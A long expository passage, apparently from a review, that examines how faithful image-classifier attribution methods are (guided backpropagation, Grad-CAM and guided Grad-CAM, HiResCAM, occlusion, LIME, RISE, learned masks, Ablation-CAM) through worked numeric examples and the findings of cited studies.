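| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |
| 4 | (41, 40) | (40, 41) | 0.9997 |

The two signals still differ by 1 in each position after four layers, but the part they share has tripled at every step. Once the map is normalised, the difference is too small to see. Sixt and colleagues picture the columns of the matrix as the edges of a cone. Any non-negative combination of the columns stays inside the cone, and each additional matrix makes the cone narrower. In their simulations with random non-negative matrices, modelled on the layers of VGG-16, the directions became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

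Some matrices don't mix the signals. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) keeps "cat" and "dog" at right angles at every layer, and the theorem excludes such cases. In convolutions, positions whose filters don't overlap stay separate in the same way. The signals can then converge at each position while the map still distinguishes one position from another, so it can show where things are in the photograph without showing which of them belongs to the class. Negative entries can also keep signals apart. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) turns both signals by 45 degrees at each layer, so the angle between them never shrinks.

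The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because its backward pass is non-linear. Its signals from different classes converge for another reason, and the effect is easiest to calculate for wide layers with random weights. Suppose the signals from two classes arrive at a layer as unrelated Gaussian values with mean zero, so their cosine similarity is about 0. The backward ReLU leaves only zeros and positive values, so the entry-by-entry products of the two signals can no longer cancel, and the similarity rises to 1/π, or about 0.32. After another layer of random weights and another backward ReLU, it is 0.49, and after a third, 0.60. Without the backward ReLU, the similarity would stay near 0 at any depth.

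Trained weights are not random, so the effect has to be measured. For each of 200 ImageNet images, Sixt and colleagues replaced the backward signal at a chosen layer with five random vectors in turn, and tracked the cosine similarity between pairs of the resulting signals on their way to the pixels. For nearly all the modified backward methods, including guided backpropagation, the similarity rose to at least 0.99, so the signal that reached the pixels carried almost no trace of the vector it started from. The exceptions were DeepLIFT, which sends back differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, and a version of LRP that amounts to multiplying the true gradient by the image.

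Sixt and colleagues then compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class using SSIM, which measures how similar two images look and equals 1 for identical images. Methods whose signals had converged scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. When they replaced the weights of VGG-16's last layer with random ones, the guided backpropagation map stayed the same. The methods split into the same two groups on ResNet-50.

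Users may not have noticed this effect sooner because of the images they tested. Sixt and colleagues point out that the images in the standard datasets contain only one class of object, so a map that ignores the class can still highlight the right object. They add that ignoring the class may do little harm in some applications, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where the disease affects the whole brain and the image contains no competing evidence.

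### Different neurons, similar pictures

Mahendran and Vedaldi had found the same problem in 2016 for individual neurons. They ran a photograph through AlexNet, an earlier classifier, and kept its forward masks and pooling positions fixed. They then ran separate backward passes from the most active neuron in a layer, another neuron chosen at random, and a random non-negative mixture of all the layer's neurons. The pictures barely differed, especially for the deepest layers. This was true of both DeconvNet and DeSaliNet, their name for a method that uses the same ReLU rules as guided backpropagation. They concluded that the picture depends largely on the masks and pooling positions, and little on the choice of neuron.

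This also casts doubt on the original use of these methods, which was to show what excites a particular unit. The early pictures came from images or patches chosen because they excited the unit strongly. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that such an image already represents the unit before any backward pass. A row of pictures that all show dog faces may therefore mostly reflect which patches the researchers selected, rather than what the backward pass found in them.

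Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the gradient map, too, depended only weakly on the chosen neuron, yet Nie and colleagues cite their 2016 paper as having observed that the map is very sensitive to the class. The two findings may be compatible. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared pictures by eye, and a gradient map looks like a fuzzy patch whose position comes mainly from the forward masks. Nie and colleagues measured distances pixel by pixel, and the speckle inside such a patch can change completely while the patch stays where it is. The networks also differed, and neither paper tested this explanation.

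The maps still contain useful information about objects in general. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them to separate the main object from the background in 4,276 ImageNet images, with a standard segmentation program to fill in the outline. They scored each result by dividing the area it shared with the true object by the total area the two covered. With AlexNet, DeSaliNet averaged 55.6%, the gradient map 57.1% and a fixed blob 46.3%. The network had learned only 215 of the 445 object categories, so many of the objects had no logit of their own. DeSaliNet and the gradient map highlight whatever stands out to the network in the foreground, even when the class in question is something else.

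### Whether some class information remains

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, argue that guided backpropagation maps do contain class information, but that normalising them for display hides it. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC2012, whose photographs may contain several labelled kinds of object, and computed a map for each class present. For almost every pixel, the maps for any two classes in the same photograph agreed on whether the value was positive. They then compared the two maps' average values before normalisation. The difference, divided by the larger average, ranged from 0 to 0.8.

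These differences in average value are weak evidence. If the dog map were the cat map with every value divided by five, the score would be 0.8, yet the two maps would highlight the same pixels in the same proportions. Such differences are consistent with Nie and colleagues' argument, because two classes can produce nearly identical pictures from signals of different total strength.

Gu and Tresp's method for bringing out the class information is more convincing. It divides each colour channel of each map by its total, subtracts one class's map from the other's and keeps only the positive differences. Suppose each map has one channel and three pixels, with values 52, 28 and 20 for cat and 24, 16 and 10 for dog. The cat values already sum to 100, and the dog values become 48, 32 and 20 as percentages of their total. The enhanced cat map is then (4, 0, 0) and the enhanced dog map is (0, 4, 0).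 The enhanced maps highlight different pixels, even though the original maps look almost alike.

The subtraction leaves a difference unless the two maps are exactly proportional. Rescaling for display can then make a difference of 4 percentage points look as strong as one of 40. The procedure therefore produces a clear picture for each class whether or not the picture has anything to do with the decision, and a separate test is needed to show that it does.

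Gu and Tresp ran such a test on images altered, like the panda, to mislead VGG-16. In one example, the enhanced map for the original photograph of a sheepdog covered the head, while the enhanced maps for the altered versions covered the background and parts of the body. The ordinary maps looked the same for all versions. Gu and Tresp then perturbed the pixels that each method ranked highest in the altered images. The network's accuracy recovered most when the pixels were ranked by enhanced guided backpropagation, which suggests that the small differences between maps carry some information about the wrong decision. However, small alterations of this kind can be fragile, so part of the recovery may have come from perturbing the image at all, regardless of which pixels were chosen. Their short workshop paper has no similar test on photographs with two kinds of object.

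The map can hardly change with the class and still contain some class information. The equation of Nie and colleagues is approximate, so a small class-specific difference can remain in two maps that look the same. Gu and Tresp's evidence counts against the stronger claim, which Nie and colleagues also make, that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. But it doesn't show that the map, as people normally display it, distinguishes between classes. Gu and Tresp say that their method depends on the two maps having nearly the same positive pixels.

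The enhanced map also addresses the narrower question of why the network scored one class above another. For the gradient map, subtracting the maps for two logits gives exactly the gradient of the difference between the logits. The backward ReLU breaks this rule, so the difference between two guided backpropagation maps has no such precise meaning. Sixt and colleagues considered a similar subtraction for LRP and concluded that it raises class sensitivity without removing the underlying convergence.

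Later work has applied the idea of contrasting classes mostly to Grad-CAM and similar methods. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compared the top 5% of pixels in the maps for each image's two most likely classes. They tested five Grad-CAM-type methods on four network architectures and two datasets, and most of the methods failed to distinguish the classes, even unrelated ones. Their remedy removes the part of a class's gradient shared with the classes that the network most often confuses with it. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) re-examines another contrastive method, also applied to Grad-CAM and similar techniques. With FullGrad, one of these techniques, the contrastive maps were entirely negative until the reviewers normalised them.

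Neither of these 2025 papers measures the class sensitivity of guided backpropagation, so the direct evidence comes from work on image classifiers between 2016 and 2020. The results for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 may not apply to the network for heart recordings in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*. An easy way to check is to compute the map for a second class and compare it with the first.

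## What guided Grad-CAM adds

To address guided backpropagation's low class sensitivity, Selvaraju and colleagues proposed in 2016 to multiply its line drawing by Grad-CAM, a coarse heat map that changes with the class. The product, guided Grad-CAM, shows the lines of the cat for "tiger cat" and the lines of the dog for "boxer". To judge whether those lines are evidence for the class, a reader needs to know whether the class information comes from the line drawing or the heat map.

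### The two formulas

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which in VGG-16 are 512 grids of 14 by 14. Write A_k(i, j) for the value of feature map k at row i and column j, y_c for the logit of class c, and Z for the number of positions in a feature map (here 196). The first step computes the gradient of the logit with respect to every entry and averages it over each feature map:

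weight(k, c) = (1/Z) × sum over i and j of ∂y_c/∂A_k(i, j)

The second step multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds them up and applies a ReLU:

Grad-CAM_c(i, j) = ReLU(sum over k of weight(k, c) × A_k(i, j))

This gives a single 14 by 14 grid. Bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between neighbouring points in proportion to distance, enlarges it to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM then multiplies the two maps at each pixel p:

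guided Grad-CAM_c(p) = enlarged Grad-CAM_c(p) × guided backpropagation_c(p)

Suppose one feature map responds mainly to cats and another mainly to dogs, and the photograph has a cat on the left, a wall in the middle and a dog on the right.

| | Cat | Wall | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature map 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" (weights 2 and −1) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
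| Grad-CAM for "boxer" (weights −1 and 2) | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The negative weights remove the wrong animal from the map. If the second weight for "tiger cat" were 0 instead of −1, the map would be 10, 0 and 2, and some of the dog would remain. Grad-CAM can have negative weights because it averages true derivatives. It also stops at the last convolutional layer, so the gradient doesn't pass through the layers below, where guided backpropagation loses most of what distinguishes the classes.

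Selvaraju and colleagues tried replacing the true derivatives with those of guided backpropagation, and the maps became much less class-specific. Localisation error on ImageNet is the share of photographs for which the predicted class or the box drawn from the map is wrong. It still fell slightly, from 59.65% to 59.14%. The error doesn't reflect the loss of class-specificity because most ImageNet photographs contain only one class. With DeconvNet's rule the error rose to 83.95%, and without the final ReLU it was 74.98%.

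### One cell covers 256 pixels

On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of a 14 by 14 map covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Grad-CAM therefore has 196 values for 50,176 pixels. Interpolation gives every pixel a value but adds no information. Along a row, the enlarged map changes from one pixel to the next by at most a sixteenth of the difference between neighbouring cells, so it can't be high on a whisker and low right beside it.

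Suppose the guided backpropagation map has the value 0.8 on a whisker and 0.4 on the edge of a cushion a few pixels away. If Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" is about 9 at both places, multiplying the two maps gives about 7.2 and 3.6, so the whisker is still twice as strong as the cushion edge. If Grad-CAM for "boxer" is 0 at both places, both products are 0 and neither line appears.

Grad-CAM selects the region, and guided backpropagation supplies every line within it, almost regardless of the class. The fine detail of a contour inside the highlighted area is therefore not class-specific evidence. Gu and Tresp found small differences between guided backpropagation maps for different classes, but multiplying by a smooth heat map doesn't make them easier to see.

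Grad-CAM's map shows only roughly where a pattern is. Because VGG-16 stacks filters and pooling layers, a unit in its last convolutional layer can respond to a window up to 196 pixels wide, although pixels near the centre usually have the most influence. The pattern behind a high value in one cell may therefore lie partly or entirely outside that cell's 16 by 16 pixel square.

Selvaraju and colleagues point out that guided Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, which they consider important for predicting that class. The network may well rely on the stripes, but they also appear in the guided backpropagation map for "boxer", which is nearly identical to the one for "tiger cat", and Grad-CAM keeps the cat as a whole. Neither method compares the stripes with the ears or the outline. Blurring only the stripes would test more directly whether the network relies on them.

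### What people saw in the maps

Selvaraju and colleagues evaluated the method with two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and a comparison against occlusion. For all three, they used networks they had trained further on PASCAL VOC 2007.

| | Workers named the right class | Preference for the better network (−2 to +2) | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
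| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% | +1.00 | 0.168 |
| Grad-CAM | not tested | not tested | 0.254 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% | +1.27 | 0.261 |

In the first study, 43 workers looked at maps of photographs that contained exactly two labelled classes, and chose which of the two each map depicted. The study compared four methods on 90 image-class pairs, and each map received nine ratings. Guessing would give 50%. Guided backpropagation scored a little below that, roughly as expected if its maps for the two classes look the same. The paper doesn't explain why the score was below 50%.

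Guided Grad-CAM improved on guided backpropagation by almost 17 percentage points but was only 11 points better than guessing. Workers still chose the wrong class nearly four times in ten. Multiplying Grad-CAM by a DeconvNet map instead worked about as well, with 61.23% accuracy in the early version of the paper and 60.37% in the 2019 version, so it seems to matter little which of the two methods draws the lines.

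The workers never saw Grad-CAM on its own, or Grad-CAM multiplied by the output of an ordinary edge detector. The edge-detector version would probably also have shown a recognisable animal in the right place. The study shows that restricting the drawing to one region helps people identify the class, but it can't show that the lines from guided backpropagation help more than ordinary edges would. Asking workers to name the class also tests whether the picture is readable, and a worker can recognise a dog from its outline even if the network relied on its fur.

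In the second study, 54 workers compared maps from two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. VGG-16 was more accurate, with a mean average precision (a standard accuracy score) of 79.09 against 69.20 for AlexNet. Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs for which both networks gave the same correct answer. With guided Grad-CAM, the workers preferred VGG-16 by 1.27 points.

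This result is interesting because the workers could not have used the predictions to tell the networks apart. But they already preferred VGG-16 by 1.00 point with guided backpropagation alone, so most of the preference didn't require a class-specific map. It might have come from the look of the drawings, because VGG-16's first filters are 3 pixels wide and AlexNet's are 11, and the theory of Nie and colleagues predicts a cleaner picture from smaller filters. A study with only two networks can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of design. Two networks with the same architecture, one of them less well trained, would make a better comparison.

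### Agreement with occlusion

To test the maps without relying on human judgement, Selvaraju and colleagues compared those from guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation with occlusion maps for 2,510 photographs. A rank correlation is 1 when two maps rank the parts of an image in the same order of importance and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.261 for guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that guided Grad-CAM was more faithful to the network.

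Grad-CAM alone reached 0.254, so the line drawing added only 0.007. Nearly all the improvement over guided backpropagation came from the coarse map, which is consistent with the resolution argument. If the fine detail shows what the network depends on, this test barely detects it.

If a map ranks regions in a similar order to occlusion, that is some evidence that it shows what the score depends on. But a correlation of 0.26 is low, so many regions must rank quite differently in the two maps. Some disagreement is inevitable, because covering certain regions raises the score. An occlusion map ranks these regions below those that have no effect, while Grad-CAM's final ReLU can set both kinds to zero.

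However high the correlation, the test can't validate individual contours. Selvaraju and colleagues tried occlusion squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged by eye that 35 was a good compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance. A 35-pixel square covers 1,225 pixels and often many lines. If covering that area lowers the score, one can't tell which line was responsible, or whether it was the colour or texture between the lines. Occlusion is also an imperfect reference because the result can depend on the square's size and fill value.

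More recent work emphasizes changing the image directly. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* argues that a plausible heat map is not enough, and that gradient methods such as Grad-CAM don't directly measure a region's causal effect on the output. Its tests hide and reveal parts of the image. It doesn't list guided Grad-CAM among its comparison methods, so its results neither confirm nor correct the earlier figures.

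Grad-CAM's coarse map can be useful without the lines from guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using images from a search engine. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network had learned a gender stereotype. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers retrained the network with more images of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy on a gender-balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The coarse map was enough to suggest the problem, and retraining provided an independent check. Sharp outlines of eyes and hair would have made the picture more striking but wouldn't have strengthened the evidence.

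### When Grad-CAM highlights the wrong place

Everything so far assumes that the coarse map selects the right region. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that it sometimes doesn't, because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each entry of a feature map by its own gradient instead of the average, then sums the results over the feature maps.

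In a network with one feature map of three positions and a single fully connected layer on top, the gradients are the weights of that layer.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Gradient | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM (average gradient 2) | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| HiResCAM | 10 | −6 | 2 |

Position 2 is the brightest in the Grad-CAM map, but it lowers the logit by 6. The HiResCAM values add up to the logit, apart from the bias, so each value is the contribution of its position. They also predict the effect of ablation in this layer. Setting position 1 to zero lowers the logit by 10, and setting position 2 to zero raises it by 6.

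Guided Grad-CAM inherits such errors. If Grad-CAM highlights position 2, guided backpropagation fills it with sharp lines, and a region that counted against the class looks like detailed evidence for it. Guided Grad-CAM also leaves out any region that Grad-CAM has missed, and this error is just as hard to notice. The product is zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero, however much detail the guided backpropagation map has there.

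Draelos and Carin measured the difference on PASCAL VOC 2012 with two networks that each ended in one fully connected layer. For the 20 object classes, the average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the locations the network used ranged from 0.63 to 3.03. The distance for HiResCAM was necessarily 0, because they defined the locations used by the same calculation that produces the HiResCAM map. The Grad-CAM distances show that averaging changes the map in real networks as well as in constructed examples.

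They also asked online workers to compare the two maps for 250 image-class pairs. In 18 of the 20 classes, workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be more focused on the object. The Grad-CAM map was also usually larger and rounder, and it overlapped slightly better with the true outlines of objects. People can therefore prefer a map that reflects the calculation of the logit less accurately. For this reason, Draelos and Carin object to judging explanations by how well they cover the object.

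Draelos and Carin, who proposed HiResCAM, also hold that only a mathematical proof can establish that a method is faithful to a type of network. This seems too strong, since one can also test a map by changing the image. Their own proof covers only positions in the last convolutional layer, whose units can respond to large parts of the photograph, and it applies only to networks with a single fully connected layer after the convolutions. VGG-16 and AlexNet, which Selvaraju and colleagues used in their human studies, have three, so neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to be faithful to them.

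The criticism doesn't apply to networks such as ResNet-50, whose averaging layer gives every position of a feature map the same gradient. In these networks, the two methods give identical maps after normalisation. However, the lines in guided Grad-CAM still come from guided backpropagation, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the combined image could look convincing even when the network's weights were random.

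## How occlusion and ablation work, and why their maps cover regions

Grad-CAM's map is coarse because the last convolutional layer is coarse. The coarseness of an occlusion map depends mostly on how large a piece of the image the person making it chooses to remove at a time, and little on the network. Every perturbation-based explanation requires choosing, in some form, how much to remove and what to put in its place, and both choices affect what the map shows.

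### What a sliding patch does to the map

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion to find out whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the whole image and record the logit of the class.
2. Cover a square with the fill value, run the network again and record how far the logit has fallen.
3. Move the square by a fixed number of pixels and repeat until it has passed over the whole image.
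4. Draw the drops as a map, giving each pixel the average drop over all the squares that covered it. (Some versions write each drop at the centre of its square instead.)

Each run returns the logits of all classes, so one set of runs yields a map for every class. Each run also shows which class has the highest logit when part of the image is missing. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face.

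The size of the square patch sets the resolution. Suppose that covering one particular pixel lowers the logit by 1 and covering anything else has no effect. In one dimension, a patch three pixels wide that moves one pixel at a time covers every pixel three times.

| Distance from the deciding pixel | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches over this pixel that also cover the deciding one | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
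| Average drop | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

One pixel has become a bump five pixels wide. In general, a patch k pixels wide spreads the score over 2k − 1 pixels in each dimension. The 35-pixel squares that Selvaraju and colleagues used would turn a single decisive pixel into a 69-by-69 blob of 4,761 pixels.

The same happens to lines. If a network relied only on a contour one pixel wide, these squares would show a band up to 69 pixels across, almost a third of the width of the image. A broad region in an occlusion map is therefore not evidence that the network used surfaces rather than contours. Occlusion also merges neighbouring causes. Suppose the pixels at positions 5 and 7 each add 1 to the logit and the pixel between them has no effect. With a patch three pixels wide, positions 5, 6 and 7 all receive 4/3.

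A smaller patch gives a finer map, but it can also change which parts of the image the map highlights. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered the same photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. This is probably because a network can do without a few pixels as long as their neighbours remain. The drop in score for a tiny patch would then show how replaceable those pixels are, rather than how much the network relies on the object they belong to.

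### Other ways to choose the region

Later methods replaced the square with regions of other shapes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. LIME greys out random sets of superpixels and runs the network on each altered image. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the class probability based on which superpixels are visible, giving more weight to the images closest to the original. Each superpixel's score is its coefficient in the formula. For a photograph classified by Google's Inception network, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the ten most important superpixels.

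Superpixels tend to end where the colour or brightness changes, so a LIME map can have sharp borders that follow an ear or a paw. The segmentation program sets these borders before the network runs, so they are no better evidence of what the network used than the lines in a guided backpropagation map.

The choice of segmentation program also matters, because the superpixels determine which areas LIME can find relevant. LIME uses Quick-Shift by default, and *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compares it with alternatives. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines the same question for scanned documents. However the image is segmented, a list of present and absent regions can't explain some network behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a network that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

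RISE does without segmentation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and switch each cell on or off with equal probability. They enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shift it by a random amount and multiply the image by it, which dims the "off" cells towards black. After 4,000 such masks for VGG-16, or 8,000 for ResNet-50, each pixel gets this score:

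score(pixel) = average of (class probability × mask value at the pixel) / average mask value

If the masks contained only zeros and ones, a pixel's score would be the average probability over all the runs in which the pixel was visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) also derives. A pixel that has no effect therefore scores the average probability over all masks, not zero, and only differences from that average are meaningful.

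Petsiuk and colleagues chose coarse masks because switching single pixels on and off can have a disproportionately large effect on a network's output, and because there are far too many possible pixel-level masks to sample. Each mask cell covers about 32 by 32 pixels, so a RISE map can't isolate a detail as small as a whisker, but it can still separate objects and classes. In a photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 gave some probability to "cow", and the RISE map for that class highlighted the one black sheep.

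A further group of methods learns the region. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse. Their mask has a value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept) at each point, and a computer adjusts it to minimise a sum of three terms:

class score of the altered image + λ₁ × area removed + λ₂ × roughness of the mask

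The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much weight a small area and a smooth shape get relative to a lower score. The mask starts as a 28 by 28 grid of values, which the method enlarges and blurs. This already rules out fine lines, and the roughness term discourages them further. An opposite version of the method looks for the smallest region that preserves the score when everything else is removed. The two versions can select different regions, as with the earlier example of a car that a network can recognise from either wheel.

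The result depends on λ₁, whose value can't be determined from the image. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids this dependence by fixing the mask's area in advance. It finds the smooth mask of that area that gives the strongest response, repeats the search for other areas, and reports the smallest mask that keeps the response above a threshold.

The most recent of these methods outlines a region, so its output is easy to confuse with a contour drawing. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes the region by its centre and the distance from there to the boundary in each direction. The distance is a constant plus K waves of increasing frequency, so 2K + 3 numbers define the shape. A penalty proportional to the square of the frequency suppresses rapid wiggles in the boundary. The method adjusts the numbers so that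 blurring the outside of the region keeps the network's internal features similar to those of the original image, while blurring the inside makes them differ. Another term keeps the area small.

The line in such a picture marks the boundary of a region rather than tracing image edges, and the penalty works against following those edges closely. Karimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the method favours rounded shapes and captures elongated objects poorly. The outline is also the same whether one wants to explain "tiger cat" or "boxer", because the method optimises a comparison of internal features that doesn't include the logit of any class.

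### Switching off feature maps

Ablation can also take place inside the network. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) give formulas for two such methods in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*. Both combine the feature maps as Grad-CAM does but compute the weights without gradients.

Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and measures the relative drop:

weight(k, c) = (logit of c − logit of c without feature map k) / logit of c

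If the logit is 10 and falls to 4 without feature map 1, that map gets a weight of 0.6. If removing feature map 2 raises the logit to 12, its weight is −0.2. Score-CAM masks the image instead. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, scales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, so only the places where the feature map is strong remain visible. The class score of the masked image minus the score of a baseline image determines the map's weight.

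In both cases, the method tests a whole feature map at once, then spreads the result over positions it didn't test separately. Suppose a feature map is strong on a dog's face and on a fence, but the network uses only the activations on the face. Ablation-CAM correctly measures the map's total effect but highlights both the face and the fence.

Ablation-CAM also tends to count strong activity twice. In ResNet-50, only an averaging layer and a weighted sum follow the last feature maps, so zeroing a feature map lowers the logit by the map's average activity times its weight in that sum. If two feature maps have the same weight in the sum but one has twice the average activity, Ablation-CAM gives that one twice the weight, then multiplies this weight by the activity again. Grad-CAM would weight both maps equally.

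The resolution is no finer than Grad-CAM's. In the ResNet-50 that Stefani and colleagues use, each value corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square.

### A derivative and a finite change

Occlusion maps are broad because of the patch. But even at the same resolution, they would differ from gradient maps, because occlusion measures how much the output depends on the part removed, while a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with an investor whose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times investment A plus 10 times investment B. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an additional dollar should go into B. But if the investor has put $100,000 into A and $1,000 into B, losing A would cost $105,000 and losing B only $10,000, so most of the present total comes from A.

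The two quantities are related. For a single pixel with value x and a fill value of zero, Ancona and colleagues show that

drop = x × (average derivative as the pixel goes from 0 to x)

In the earlier example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the derivative is 1 when x is below 1 and 0 when x is above it. Its average between 0 and 2 is therefore 1/2, and the drop is 2 × 1/2 = 1. The gradient map uses only the derivative at x = 2, which is 0. This relation between the average and the drop holds for the true derivative, but guided backpropagation alters the derivative at every ReLU, so multiplying the change in input by the average of its maps along the path need not give the drop.

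Removing things one at a time can also miss what the output depends on. For example, a network with two inputs might compute min(1, a + b), which equals 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). At a = b = 1, the output is 1, and either input is enough to keep it there. The derivatives are therefore zero, and removing only a or only b doesn't change the output. Removing both lowers it to 0. A network that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) also outputs 1 at a = b = 1, but removing either input lowers its output to 0.

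| At a = b = 1 | min(1, a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative for each input | 0 | 1 |
| Drop after removing one input | 0 | 1 |
| Drop after removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each input | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The drops from removing one input at a time add up to 0 with min(1, a + b) and to 2 with ReLU(a + b − 1), although the output is 1 in both networks. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, corrects the total. It is each input's average contribution when the inputs are added one by one in every possible order. Each input gets 1/2 in both networks, because the first input added contributes the full 1 with min(1, a + b), and the last one does with ReLU(a + b − 1). Unlike the single drops, the Shapley values therefore don't show whether the inputs can replace each other or depend on each other.

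Methods that remove random combinations also detect the redundant pair. For min(1, a + b), RISE with equal odds of keeping or removing each input gives a score of 1 to each of the pair and 0.75 to a pixel that has no effect. Integrated Gradients also detects the pair, giving each input 1/2. It averages the true gradient along a straight path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel. Finding redundant evidence therefore depends on whether a method evaluates the model beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the image and changes more than one input at a time, not on whether it uses perturbation or gradients.

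This kind of redundancy occurs in trained networks. Ancona and colleagues studied a network that classifies handwritten digits, using an image of a zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the zero, while removing one pixel at a time gave it very low scores. When they removed pixels in the order of each ranking, the single-pixel ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. They interpret this to mean that the pixels in the middle matter together, even though none of them matters much alone.

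No set of scores can fully solve this problem. For min(1, a + b), both scores must be 0 to predict the single removals, but they must add up to 1 to predict the joint removal. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for the methods they study, the scores predict every joint removal only if the network behaves linearly.

Some recent methods therefore search for combinations of regions. A greedy search adds one region at a time, choosing whichever raises the score most. Suppose that region c alone gives a score of 0.2, that a and b each give 0 alone, and that a and b together give 1. The greedy search starts with c and reaches only 0.2 with two regions. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* addresses this by sampling whole sets of a fixed size and concentrating on those that score well. The method returns the best set it has tried, which may not be the best possible.

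### The fill creates evidence of its own

A network needs a value for every pixel, so missing pixels have to be replaced, and the replacement becomes part of a new image. The one-filter network from the section on edges shows how this can affect the score. Its signal was 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, its filter was (−1, 0, +1), and its score was 2. The gradient map marked positions 3 to 6, around the step. Below is the score with a patch of width three at each possible position.

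| Patch covers positions | 1–3 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 4–6 | 5–7 | 6–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with fill value 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with fill value 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Score with fill value 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Covering the step never lowers the score. For example, filling positions 3 to 5 with zeros turns the signal into 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which moves the step by one position, and the filter responds to it there. Filling positions 5 to 7 with zeros moves the step to the end of the signal, where only one unit can respond, and the score falls to 1. The map therefore highlights the bright end when the fill value is 0 and the dark end when it is 1, while the gradient map shows an edge at neither end.

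In a longer signal, zeros might cover three positions in the middle of a long bright stretch. The signal then falls and rises again, and the new rise increases the score from 2 to 4. An occlusion map would show the plain bright stretch as strong evidence against the class, although the score rose only because the patch created an edge.

Occlusion correctly shows here that the network doesn't need the rise in brightness at one particular place, because it responds to a rise anywhere. The map is misleading only if a reader takes "removing these pixels had no effect" to mean "the network did not respond to these pixels". A gradient map avoids this problem because it requires no fill, but it doesn't show what would happen if the pixels were gone.

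A photograph with a grey square in it is also unlike anything in the network's training data, so a drop in the score may reflect the oddity of the image rather than the loss of evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues also describe the opposite risk, that the shape of the altered region adds evidence. For example, a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon.

Learned masks are especially vulnerable to artifacts, because the computer searches for any mask that lowers the score. Fong and Vedaldi show one mask that should have deleted a pole but instead added sharp artificial structures to the sky, and another that added swirls along the rim of a cup. They found this more likely when the mask replaced pixels with a constant colour or random noise than when it blurred them, since the first two can create sharp contrasts. To reduce the problem, they smoothed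 the mask and shifted it slightly at random during the search, so that no result could depend on its exact position.

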